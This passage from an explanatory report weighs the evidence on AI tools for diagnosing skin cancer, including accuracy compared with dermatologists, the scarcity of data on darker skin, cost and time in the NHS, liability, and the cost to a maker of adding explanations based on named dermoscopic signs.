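| Algorithm | 602 (92%) | 618 (67%) |
| Either one | 623 (95%) | 545 (59%) |
| Both | 458 (70%) | 833 (91%) |

The algorithm found far more melanomas but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was only slightly higher, at 79.8% compared with 78.1%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The doctors also removed the other 174 melanomas, because they had judged every lesion suspicious enough to remove.

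Heinlein and colleagues report that at least one of the two, dermatologist or algorithm, was right about 95% of the melanomas and 91% of the other lesions, and suggest that a combination could beat either alone. But neither simple rule, diagnosing melanoma whenever either one does or only when both do, achieves both figures. To get both, somebody would have to know which to believe in each of the 453 cases where the two disagreed. A good explanation would be most valuable in those cases, but the study doesn't show that any existing explanation would help.

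The results also varied in ways an explanation wouldn't fix. The algorithm's balanced accuracy ranged from 61.5% at one hospital, which contributed only 66 lesions, to 85.2% at another. On palms and soles it was 64.9%, compared with 79.8% for the dermatologists. The researchers told the doctors to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings, so the study doesn't show how the algorithm would handle the ink on the man's back.

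Another prospective study gave dermatologists the AI's result and let them change their minds. Allen and colleagues report that dermatologists using Moleanalyzer pro improved in both sensitivity and specificity, and that unnecessary removals of benign nevi fell by 19.2%. This kind of study is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system than a comparison between the AI and doctors, because it measures what the doctors did with the AI's result.

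DermaSensor's authorisation in 2024 also rested on clinical accuracy. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% in the main trial, so nearly four out of five harmless lesions would get "Investigate Further". The FDA accepted this for a device that supports referrals, and in one reader study the device raised primary care doctors' sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4%. But Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that an earlier device, evidently the melanoma detector MelaFind, had a specificity of 10% and disappeared from the market because it led to unnecessary biopsies and had limited clinical use.

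### Skin tone, time, liability and payment

Most of the evidence comes from people with light skin. Dermatologists commonly classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and never burns. Only six of the 1,716 patients in the German study had type V or VI. DermaSensor's training data included 11 people known to have these types. Under the device's stated limitations, doctors should rely mainly on their own clinical concern when referring patients with types IV to VI for suspicious pigmented lesions.

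NICE wants a healthcare professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin until more data are available. The company reported that DERM had missed no cancers in people with skin types V and VI, but NICE's committee noted that the numbers were small. If a study contained 30 cancers and the system found them all, the true share of missed cancers could still be nearly 10%. A heatmap or a list of signs can't make up for the lack of data, although it might help a doctor notice an odd result in an individual patient.

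The NHS is short of dermatologists, so time matters. Heatmaps added only a few seconds per X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, but having a specialist look at the case at all takes much longer. Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM, used alone, could let about half of patients leave without seeing a dermatologist, while around 1% of people would go home with a malignant lesion, usually a basal cell carcinoma. Requiring a dermatologist to read an explanation of every result would remove most of the time saved.

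DERM costs £30 per referral, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the case. NICE could not tell whether this is good value compared with having dermatologists assess photographs without AI. The company's economic model assumes that DERM has a specificity of 42% in practice, while estimates for dermatologists working from photographs range from 35% to 84.3%. Of 940 lesions that are not cancer, DERM would then flag about 545, and dermatologists would flag between about 150 and 610. DERM's value therefore depends heavily on the specificity of the local service.

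Explanations don't settle who is liable for a mistake either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that radiologists remain accountable for their clinical judgement, while doctors, hospitals and manufacturers may share legal liability, depending on the country. A record of the signs a system reported might help a dermatologist defend her decision, or it might show that she overlooked a warning.

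### What a concept system costs its maker

A maker that wants its system to explain diagnoses with named signs has to pay specialists to label images, but the cost may be modest. If a dermatologist needed three minutes per image, labeling the 3,611 images behind the 2024 melanoma system would take about 180 hours. That is little work compared with the main trial of Nevisense, which recruited 1,951 patients at 22 sites.

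Agreeing on the labels is probably harder than paying for them. Clinicians in the 2024 reader study often picked different signs for the same lesion. A maker therefore has to choose a vocabulary that many customers will apply differently or reject, as happened with the term "melanoma simulator".

Melanoma is also the easy case, because dermatologists have several published checklists for it. DERM has to recognise squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma and several benign growths as well. Its maker would need signs and a rule for each, and where doctors have no agreed checklist, it would have to invent one and persuade them to use it. NICE's clinical experts already complain that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer, and adding more types would require more concepts and labels.

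DermaSensor and Nevisense could hardly report named dermoscopic signs, because they measure light and electrical resistance instead of taking a picture that a doctor can read. The maker of an imaging product could add signs, but would take on extra regulatory work. Under the FDA's 2026 order, the label must help doctors interpret all of a device's outputs and identify the risks of misreading them. A list of seven signs would presumably count as seven more outputs. A company that can win approval with a score alone has little commercial reason to do that work unless customers ask for the signs or a trial shows that they improve diagnoses.
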